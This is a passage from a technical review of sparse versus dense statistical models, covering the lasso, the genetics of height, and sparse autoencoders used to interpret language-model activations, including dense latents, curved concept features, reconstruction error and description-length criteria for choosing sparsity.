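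Later work on forecasting and asset pricing is also mixed. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (Gruber and Kastner, 2022) found that whether sparse or dense priors forecast the US economy better depends on the variable and the period. *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) reports strong support for a dense model of asset returns, in a field that usually works with about five factors, and imposing sparsity made the model perform worse. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), the dense model performed better when there were fewer candidate factors, but the sparse model did slightly better with the largest set, with a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return per unit of risk) of 3.59 against 3.53. The margin is small, but it fits the idea that sparse models work better when there is a richer set of candidates to choose from.

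### Sparse in one description, dense in another

The number of nonzero effects also depends on how the variables are coded. Suppose the average outcome is 10 in three regions and 14 in a fourth, and a regression estimates each region's difference from a reference region. If the reference is one of the first three, the differences are 0, 0 and 4, so there is one nonzero coefficient. If the reference is the fourth, all three differences are −4, so there are three nonzero coefficients. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions either way, but the lasso does not, because it penalizes the coefficients.

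Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured how much this matters in practice. They re-estimated three published studies that had used sparse methods to choose control variables, the background factors a researcher adjusts for when estimating a causal effect. One was the study of abortion and crime behind Micro 1. Some of its control variables are redundant, and there are about three trillion ways to choose which ones to drop. Least squares gives the same estimate whichever choice is made. The sparse estimate of the effect on violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109 across a random selection of these choices, with a standard error of about 0.1. Changing the point at which variables were centred before squaring and multiplying them could also change the sign of the estimated effects on violent crime and murder.

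In the second study, on jobs for Black workers in the American South after the Second World War, the estimate ranged from 0.242 to 0.657. In the third, on moral values and voting, the estimates were steadier, and the choice of reference categories moved them by at most half a standard error.

Kolesár and colleagues then tested the sparsity assumption in two ways. If a few controls are enough, a sparse estimate should agree with least squares up to sampling error, and the lasso should leave only slightly more variation unexplained than least squares does. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. For five of those six, at least one test rejected it under every one of the many recodings they tried.

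Murder was among the six. This conflicts much less than it seems to with the sparse result for Micro 1, because the rejection came from the regression that predicts the *abortion rate* from the controls. The regression that predicts the murder rate, which Giannone and colleagues studied, showed no sign of violating sparsity (a p-value of 43%). The same controls can evidently be sparse for one outcome and dense for another.

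A signal that is dense in one set of coordinates can be sparse in another, but researchers have to find the right coordinates. Kolesár and colleagues show that a random rotation almost never keeps a sparse signal sparse. With 50 or more variables, the chance is on the order of $10^{-21}$ or less. Researchers have found good coordinates for photographs. Nearly every pixel in an image is nonzero, but the image can be rewritten in terms of wavelets, which are small localised wave patterns. In a megapixel example reproduced in *Statistical Learning with Sparsity*, a 2015 textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright, keeping the 25,000 largest wavelet coefficients and discarding the other 97.5% makes hardly any visible difference.

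Giannone and colleagues point out that any regression can be made to look sparse afterwards by constructing coordinates with one axis pointing along the answer. They therefore count predictors only in coordinates fixed in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its coordinates from the data, so its results are sparse partly because the coordinates were fitted to make them so. This is harder than finding sparse coordinates for one regression, because a single dictionary has to work for millions of activations, but sparsity alone still doesn't show that the model itself uses those coordinates.

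### Height and the genome

Genetic studies have much larger samples, and the history of one trait shows how a strict cutoff can hide a dense signal. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands or millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for a correlation with a trait. Because there are so many tests, a variant counts as a discovery only if its correlation passes a very strict threshold.

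By 2010 such studies had linked about 50 variants to height. Together they explained around 5% of the variation between people, while family studies suggested that genes account for about 80%. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010), Yang and colleagues fitted 294,831 variants at once, giving each a small random effect, much as ridge regression does. Using data on 3,925 people, they estimated that the variants jointly explained 45% of the variation. Much of the missing signal was spread over effects too small to pass the threshold individually, as in the lasso example with one large coefficient and a hundred small ones.

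Larger samples later made it possible to detect many of those effects individually. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants, in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these explain about 40% of the variation in height. An explanation with twelve thousand variants is dense by any ordinary standard, but a statistician could call it sparse because they are only around 1% of the variants tested.

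Height is polygenic, meaning that it depends on many genetic variants. In *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017), Boyle, Li and Pritchard estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. They also estimated that 62% of common variants are associated with it, many because people tend to inherit them together with a variant that has a real effect. To explain this, they proposed the "omnigenic" model, in which a modest number of core genes act directly on a trait and nearly every other gene active in the relevant cells influences those core genes through dense regulatory networks. The model attributes most of the heritability to these peripheral genes, which have tiny individual effects but are very numerous.

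Wray and colleagues replied in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018). They accept that common diseases are highly polygenic but dispute that each has a small set of core genes, and they argue that the search for one should not guide the design of studies. Counting associated variants cannot settle whether a short mechanism lies behind the dense signal, because thousands of variants could act through a few genes or through many partly independent routes.

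### The bet on sparsity

Although dense signals are this common, statisticians often use methods that assume sparsity. They usually justify this with the "bet on sparsity" principle from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001). The principle recommends methods that work well on sparse problems because, as *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* puts it, "no procedure does well in dense problems".

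The argument for betting on sparsity depends on how much data there is per unknown. Suppose there are 200 observations and 5,000 coefficients. If most of the coefficients are nonzero, no method can determine them from 200 observations. If only ten are nonzero, the lasso and related methods can often estimate them well, even when we don't know which ten. Betting on sparsity therefore helps if the truth is sparse and supposedly does little harm if it is dense, since no method would have worked in that case anyway. Gelman, in a contribution to the discussion of *Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis*, compares the bet to Pascal's wager.

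The bet on sparsity is an argument about what can be estimated. Like Pascal's wager, it gives a reason to act as if the signal were sparse but no evidence that it is. It also doesn't justify reading a lasso's output as a list of causes, because the lasso will produce a short list even when the signal is dense.

Betting on sparsity can also do harm when the true signal is dense. Dense problems are called hopeless because each coefficient can't be recovered, but people often want something else. Yang and colleagues could not say which variants affected height, but they could estimate how much of its variation the variants explained together. Ridge regression can predict well from many small effects without estimating any one of them accurately. Gelman, who thinks that no effect in social science is exactly zero, argues that a dense setting has no discrete underlying model to recover, so failing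 to recover one is no loss. He still sees practical reasons to use sparse models, which can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable. He also expects sparsity to suit fields with distinct things to find, such as the compounds in a substance or the stars in an image.

The bet on sparsity applies especially to autoencoders. Training text is plentiful, but an autoencoder has to reconstruct each token's activation separately. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, it has 65,536 unknown strengths to fit to the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2b activation. Infinitely many combinations fit exactly, so choosing between them requires an extra assumption. Sparsity is a reasonable one to try, but the autoencoder will return a short list of latents whether the model's computation is sparse or dense.

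## Do language models compute with dense or distributed signals?

We cannot tell from an autoencoder's short list of latents whether a model's computation is sparse, so researchers have studied the latents that stay active even though training favors sparsity, the geometry of particular concepts, and the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

"Dense" can mean three things here. One is that a feature is active on most inputs. For example, a model has to keep track of how far into a sentence it is at every token. An autoencoder must either use one of its active latents on such a feature at every token or leave the feature out of every reconstruction.

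A concept can also occupy several dimensions. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, it needs two dimensions to represent them. An autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many latents that each respond to one stretch of it, so a reader sees separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents rather than the circle.

Finally, a computation can be distributed over many directions or components, just as the genetic signal for height is distributed over many variants. In that case, a sparse method can make a small, concentrated part of the mechanism look like the whole mechanism.

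These kinds of density can occur separately. A feature for sentence position is always active but may need only one direction, while the circle representing weekdays needs two dimensions but matters only when the text involves a day.

### Latents that fire all the time

Some latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens even in autoencoders trained to be sparse. They are hard to interpret from the text they fire on, and some researchers have added penalties to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these latents are artefacts of training, counting a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens.

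They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, erased the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents, though it should have had some if training produced them regardless of the data. When they instead erased the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder had many more dense latents. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not eliminate dense latents.

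This is good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the activations, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and erasing the latents' directions would remove these mixtures too.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a signal that can be positive or negative, such as one that marks a token as early or late in a sentence. A single latent's firing rate can therefore understate how dense the signal is. If each latent in a pair fires on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, the signal they represent is active on 80%.

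Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | Which of the current text's main ideas is active | Steering shifts the continuation towards that idea |
| Nullspace | For some, how confident the model is in its next token | Removing one changes the spread of the model's predictions |
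| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts firing fairly well in early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair closely matches this direction |

The context-binding latents seem to change meaning from text to text, so a fixed label would describe them badly. One pair in layer 12 switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. For the pairs where steering worked best, a language model judged whether each continuation matched examples of what the latents had fired on. It was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came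 from other texts.

The nullspace latents lie largely in directions that have almost no effect on what the model's output layer computes. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 are of this kind, but three-quarters of them are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all the dense latents at that layer.

Dense latents can take up much of a small L0. Layer 25 had 21 dense alphabet latents, about 20% of its dense latents, so it had roughly 105 dense latents in all. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token. An autoencoder with an L0 of 10 could not include them all and still have room for latents specific to the token.

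Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and most of their interpretations come from one model. At least several of the always-on features are real, but nobody knows how many there are.

### Reasoning and the word "wait"

Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary text, and keeping those that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity biases this search towards words that accompany reasoning, such as "wait". They model an activation during reasoning as

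$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to one another and to $v_1$. Its total size stays about the same as $k$ grows, so each direction carries less of it.

This model's dictionary is perfect, with one latent for each direction. An L1 penalty then subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each direction's size and sets any direction smaller than that to zero, as the lasso does with a single variable.

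Suppose that $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue comes out as 0.75, whatever happens in the other directions. The fate of the varying part depends on how many directions share it:

| Directions sharing the variation | Typical size in each | Share of directions that survive | Share of total squared size recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 62% | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 21% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

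With 100 directions, the autoencoder keeps the cue and loses practically everything else, even though the two parts started out equally large. Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. For a TopK rule with $K$ active latents, they show that the expected share is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr)$$

Ten latents can therefore recover at most about 17% of a signal spread evenly over 1,000 directions.

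Because the dictionary is correct from the start, sparsity alone causes the loss. But the result depends on the variation having no structure. If reasoning fell into a few recurring types, an autoencoder could learn a latent for each type and represent them sparsely. The theorem applies to evenly spread signals, but it doesn't show that reasoning is one.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, with 100 candidate latents in each. Ma and colleagues first took text with no reasoning in it and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated a latent. This increased activation in 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting small effects and taking the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of candidates.

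They then examined 248 of the candidates that had not responded. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detected and to write counterexamples: text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

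This was a strict test. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so even a latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably have failed. Ma and colleagues also steered one model with its top three candidates. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell with two of the candidates and didn't change with the third.

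The experiments give good reason to doubt any single latent labelled "reasoning" on the basis of such a comparison. Their results are consistent with distributed reasoning, but they do not test for it directly because they examine latents one at a time. The same results could arise if the search picked the wrong latents.

### Circles and other curved concepts

A group of dimensions counts as one multi-dimensional feature only if it cannot be split into simpler ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate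 narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping autoencoder latents with similar directions. It then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like what day comes two days after Monday. The test moved the representation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle carried most of the information that the models used for this task.

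A circle has many equally good sparse descriptions. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and an autoencoder has seven evenly spaced latents and can use only one at a time. The average squared error is about 0.065. Rotating all seven latents by the same angle leaves both the error and L0 unchanged, so the data give no reason to prefer one arrangement over another.

If the autoencoder can use two latents at a time, the seven latents can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two neighbouring latents. Four latents can also do this if they form two opposite pairs along any two perpendicular axes in the plane. Two training runs could therefore learn the same plane but have no latents in common there.

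*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies this problem for curved surfaces in general, or manifolds. In the best case, called capture, a few latents span the whole surface and the same ones fire everywhere on it. In shattering, different latents cover different patches. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire, and no small group accounts for the surface.

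Researchers planted 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in synthetic data with 128 dimensions. The latents captured the shapes best when about four were active. Using fewer split the shapes into fragments, and using more diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. Averaged over concepts and designs, reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. For calendar years, for example, some latents fired every ten years, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The researchers suggest that this also explains why steering with one latent often works poorly, since it pushes the activation off the curved surface instead of along it.

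However, the best-known example, the weekday circle, may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. They also didn't find anything that the model stores between the days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did. Moving activations along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

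This favours a sparse description of weekdays. If weekdays occupy only seven points on the circle, seven latents, each pointing at one of those points, can reconstruct every day with a single active latent. Rotating the latents would make the fit worse.

Engels and Bhalla had both seen signs of continuity, but in later layers. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes when they intervened close to the output, so layer depth may explain part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and concepts such as temperature or colour could still be continuous. Even for weekdays, neighbouring days are far from perpendicular within the plane of the circle, so they do not fit the simplest picture, in which features are perpendicular.

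### What the autoencoder leaves out

The reconstruction error could also contain dense signals. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls as dictionaries grow but appears to level off above zero, and they suggested that some of the activation has a denser structure than latents can represent.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a linear map to predict the autoencoders' reconstruction error from the original activation. They could predict about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. This suggests that autoencoders largely miss some whole subspaces.

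In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the other half of the error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, but it shrank as L0 rose and more latents were active. We would expect this if part of the activation is dense. But the autoencoder may create some of this error itself, because cutting off small values produces errors that no linear map can predict. Both kinds of error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

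### The case for sparse features

The best theoretical argument for sparsity is that a dense code has no preferred coordinates. If a dictionary $D$ with strengths $z$ reconstructs an activation, then for any rotation $R$

$$Dz = (DR^{\top})(Rz)$$

The rotated dictionary $DR^{\top}$ with strengths $Rz$ gives exactly the same reconstruction as $D$ with strengths $z$. Without another criterion, we have no reason to think the individual coordinates in either version mean anything.

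*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that sparsity removes most of this freedom. Suppose every activation uses only one of two coordinates, so the strengths are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, both strengths have a magnitude of about 0.71 for every activation, and L0 has doubled from 1 to 2. The original coordinates are sparse because of a pattern in the data, and a researcher can find them without knowing them in advance.

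This works only if the data are sparse in some set of coordinates. It fails for points spread evenly around a circle, because they are equally sparse under every rotation of the axes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with dense latents, which fire together so often that an autoencoder may find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it.

The coordinates that give the sparsest description may also differ from those the model uses. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of coloured shapes. Describing a shape takes two active latents if the autoencoder has five, for "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", but only one if it has six for combinations such as "red circle" and "blue square". Training a large autoencoder for sparsity therefore favours the combined latents, even if the model represents colour and shape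 separately.

Experiments also provide evidence for sparse features. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists several studies that used individual latents to steer a model's refusals, its learning from examples in the prompt, or its choice of which knowledge to use. Ma and colleagues, despite their results on reasoning, credit Ferrando and colleagues (2025) with finding directions that track whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these directions affects whether the model declines to answer or invents facts.

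These results are hard to explain if latents are only a convenient summary, but a latent can control a behaviour without being most of the mechanism. Strengthening a latent for "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then recheck its work, even though the latent represents only the word. Comparisons with raw activations are also mixed. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that latents did not consistently beat raw activations at classifying text on one benchmark, and had no uniform advantage in locating causal variables on another. It adds that newer autoencoders, including its own, have answered the objection about classification.

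### One sparsity level for the whole model

Since some signals are sparse and others are dense, a single sparsity level is unlikely to suit a whole model. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense latents is stable through most of the middle layers and rises in the model's last two layers. The directions that dense latents span also change between the early, middle and final layers. Because dense latents count toward L0, an L0 that allows enough specific features at layer 12 may be too low at layer 25.

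The same problem occurs within a layer. Even in a JumpReLU autoencoder, every active latent adds the same penalty $\lambda$ to the loss. A latent for sentence position adds it at nearly every token, while one for a rare chemical adds it only occasionally. Raising L0 for the whole dictionary would allow for the position latent, but it could also spread a concept that needs only two or three latents across more of them.

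One alternative is to treat dense signals separately. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest adding a dense side channel of a few directions with no sparsity constraint, so that the sparse latents only need to explain the rest. Sun and colleagues also propose reserving part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces. For curved concepts, the sparsity level could apply to groups of latents, so that a circle counts as one active part even though it takes two numbers to describe.

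Comparisons of L0 between layers can also mislead, because dense latents may make up more of the L0 at one layer than at another. Suppose that autoencoders at two layers both have an L0 of 50, but 10 of the active latents are dense in one and 30 are dense in the other. The first has 40 active latents left to represent details specific to the token, and the second has 20.

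## Can reconstruction error or description length choose the sparsity?

Researchers usually compare autoencoder designs by plotting each trained autoencoder as a point, with its sparsity (L0) on one axis and its reconstruction error on the other. Autoencoders of the same design form a curve. For example, Gao and colleagues plotted several designs with 32,768 latents each, and TopK had a lower error than the original L1 design at the same L0.

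The plot is much less useful for choosing a point on the curve, because error is always lowest at the dense end, and at low L0 a correct dictionary can have higher error than an incorrect one.

### The 2024 scaling law

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to autoencoders trained on GPT-4. It predicts the error from the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

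An error of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of 0.42 at $k = 32$, 0.37 at 64, 0.34 at 128 and 0.30 at 256. Each doubling of $k$ removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so there is no natural place to stop increasing $k$. The curve of error against $k$ looks bent on ordinary axes but almost straight on logarithmic ones, so an "elbow" may come from the choice of axes.

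The second term, about 0.20 at $k = 32$, is the error that would remain with unlimited latents. This can't be a true limit, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything with one active latent. The formula describes autoencoders of the sizes that Gao and colleagues trained, and they restrict it to small $k$.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that a larger dictionary can lower reconstruction error without finding more features. They treated training as a problem of dividing latents among features. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one latent, so further latents go to rarer features. But a circular feature can use many latents, each of which lowers the error slightly.

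In one simulation, the most common feature was of this second kind and all the others were simple. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the latents were used on the most common one. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this. When they trained small autoencoders on shapes whose points varied in distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped helping. Real features may be more like those shapes.

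### Testing on held-out data

Held-out data don't solve the problem for autoencoders. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained 288 autoencoders on DINOv3, a vision model. The latents were grouped into blocks that switch on together, so that one block could represent a curved concept. The share of variation explained on held-out data rose with the total number of blocks, the number active at once and the number of latents in each block, so choosing by held-out error would have meant choosing the largest value of every setting.

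Reconstruction error does have a minimum if a researcher trains a TopK autoencoder at one $k$ and then changes $k$ during testing. Gao and colleagues found that the error improved slightly just above the training value and then became much worse as $k$ increased further. But the location of this minimum depends on the $k$ used in training, so it doesn't show which L0 is right.

In a regression on a small sample, held-out error has a minimum, but the lasso tends to select too many variables there because its penalty $\lambda$ also shrinks the real coefficients by $\lambda/2$.

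Suppose that 10 of 1,000 uncorrelated variables have a coefficient of 10 and the other 990 have no effect. Sampling noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the penalty that predicts best with one that keeps out nearly all the noise variables:

| $\lambda/2$ | Noise variables kept, on average | Total squared error of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 51 | 61 |
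| 3.7 | 0.2 | 147 |

The higher penalty selects almost exactly the right variables but predicts much worse, because it subtracts 3.7 from each of the ten real coefficients. At the lower penalty, the 51 noise variables have little effect on the predictions because their coefficients are small. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, selects the penalty that predicts best, so it favours the lower one.

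Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed this on data about vitamin production in bacteria. They shuffled the measurements of all but 6 of 4,088 genes, so any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome was due to chance. Cross-validation chose a model that included 14 shuffled genes. The model could include at most six unshuffled genes, so at least 70% of its genes were noise.

A similar conflict arises in autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low penalty and then cutting off weak latents was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same sparsity by training with a high penalty.

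### Counting bits

Gao and colleagues also point out that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because the same number of active latents can carry more information when they come from a larger dictionary. The minimum description length principle accounts for this information. It favours the model that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model itself.

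Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to autoencoders. Suppose the receiver already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender must state which latents fired and how strongly. Identifying one latent out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes $B$ bits, so the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0 \,(B + \log_2 D)$$

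Their main example is an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each strength. They compared it with sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, and with an extreme dictionary that has a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens:

| Code | Numbers sent | Bits to identify each | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 768 | 0 | 5,376 |
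| Autoencoder | 65 | 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 | 1,999 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, but they seem to have multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The extreme code is still longer than the autoencoder's after this correction. It also requires an impossibly large dictionary, which the formula doesn't count. This omission hardly matters for the ordinary autoencoder, because its dictionary would add about 0.3 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens.

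Under the formula, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit for every active latent, so it shortens the code only if L0 can fall from 65 to 62 or below without increasing the error. Minimising L0 alone would favour the larger dictionary even if L0 fell only slightly.

The fourfold saving over the raw activation is misleading because most of it comes from tolerating some error. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code could send the 768 raw numbers with the same 7% error in at most about 1,470 bits. The autoencoder's code could also be shortened to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active latents doesn't matter. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2's activations are sparse.

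### A minimum on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues then looked for the shortest code on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different widths and values of L0, all with a test error of 0.0150. They rounded each latent's strength to roughly 5 bits and calculated the code length from how often each value occurred.

The code was shortest at an intermediate L0. Narrow autoencoders with many active latents had long codes because they had to include the strength of each active latent, and their latents looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide autoencoders with few active latents needed more bits to identify which latents had fired, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. Where the code was shortest, the latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

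This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting. But the autoencoders reconstructed images, not a network's activations, and nobody knows the correct list of parts for a handwritten digit. The experiment also used only one error level, and the minimum could move at another.

### Does the method need equal reconstruction?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because the method compares only autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed width, requiring an error of 0.0150 would leave only one L0 to consider. On MNIST, Ayonrinde and colleagues had to change the width as well to compare values of L0.

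The objection is right about that procedure, but a fuller version of description length avoids it. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, also count the bits needed to send whatever the reconstruction missed. Every candidate then reproduces the data equally well, but a poor reconstruction needs more bits to correct. An extra active part is worth including if describing it takes fewer bits than it saves on the correction. This can determine the number of active parts even when the dictionary is fixed, and the number can differ from one piece of an image to the next.

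Fel and colleagues used a similar count for DINOv3, adding up the bits needed to encode which blocks fired, their strengths, the leftover error and the dictionary. This count can be used to compare values of L0 at one width, but someone has to choose the step size to which the leftover error is rounded. Ramírez and Sapiro could use steps of one because the pixels in their digital images were whole numbers, but activations have no such natural step. With a finer step, the leftover error takes more bits to encode, which favours more active latents.

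To set the precision, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until its performance on other tasks suffered. The model classified images and divided them into regions almost as well as before, as long as the rounded activations kept about 80% of the variation. To retain 95% of its accuracy at estimating depth, it needed about 90%. The precision required, and therefore the shortest code, can depend on the task.

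How large an error seems also depends on how performance is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, the altered model scored 98.2% on a common scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0%. Yet it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Even with the precision fixed, the minimum in code length may be too shallow to identify a single best number. Fel and colleagues used code length mainly to choose the number of latents per block. The best number was between 2 and 4 in one design and between 1 and 3 in another. They consider the general advantage of blocks reliable, but not any single best value.

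### The shortest code and the model's own code

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that autoencoders can compress activations because the true features are sparse. If so, a short code is some evidence of a good dictionary. But as with the coloured shapes, the shortest code may combine features that the model represents separately. Ramírez and Sapiro treat the probability models behind their codes as tools and do not claim that these models describe the data's true nature.

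Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analysed this problem for perpendicular concepts of equal strength, measuring code length by L0. If every latent represents one concept, each active latent removes one unit of squared error. A latent that combines two concepts removes two units when both are present, while adding only one to L0. When the best autoencoder at a given L0 uses such mixtures, any autoencoder with unmixed latents must have a higher L0 or a higher error.

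Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation predicts it only roughly at best. But their analysis leaves out bias terms, and adding one in the earlier hedging calculation made mixing depend on correlation.

Counting bits instead of active latents reduces the pressure to mix concepts but doesn't remove it. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-or-off features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other also has a latent for "A and B", which fires in place of the other two when both features are present. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs:

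| Inputs with both features | L0, separate latents | L0, with combined latent | Bits, separate latents | Bits, with combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

A combined latent for features A and B lowers L0 whether or not they often occur together. It shortens the description only when they often occur together, even if the model represents A and B separately in both cases.

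The result also depends on how the sender encodes the latents. The figures in the table assume that the sender encodes each latent independently, ignoring that B is more likely when A is present. In the second case, a code that used this dependence would need only 0.848 bits with the separate latents, which would make them the better choice.

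## Can a single lasso penalty separate true variables from false ones?

When there are many real effects and the variables have small chance correlations, there may be no lasso penalty that selects the right variables, so a better way of choosing the penalty may not help. Real samples almost always have such correlations. In the earlier example with ten real effects among 1,000 variables, the variables were exactly uncorrelated. One penalty there selected almost exactly the right variables, but cross-validation chose a lower penalty because it predicted better.

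When $\lambda$ is very high, every coefficient is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, the variable with the strongest link to the outcome enters first, and others follow one by one, though a variable occasionally drops out again. This sequence of models is called the lasso path. If every true variable entered before any irrelevant one, a $\lambda$ just above the value where the first irrelevant variable enters would give exactly the right model.

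The papers on this question halve the squared error in the lasso's formula, so from here on the lasso subtracts $\lambda$ from each coefficient instead of $\lambda/2$.

### When the right variables do come first

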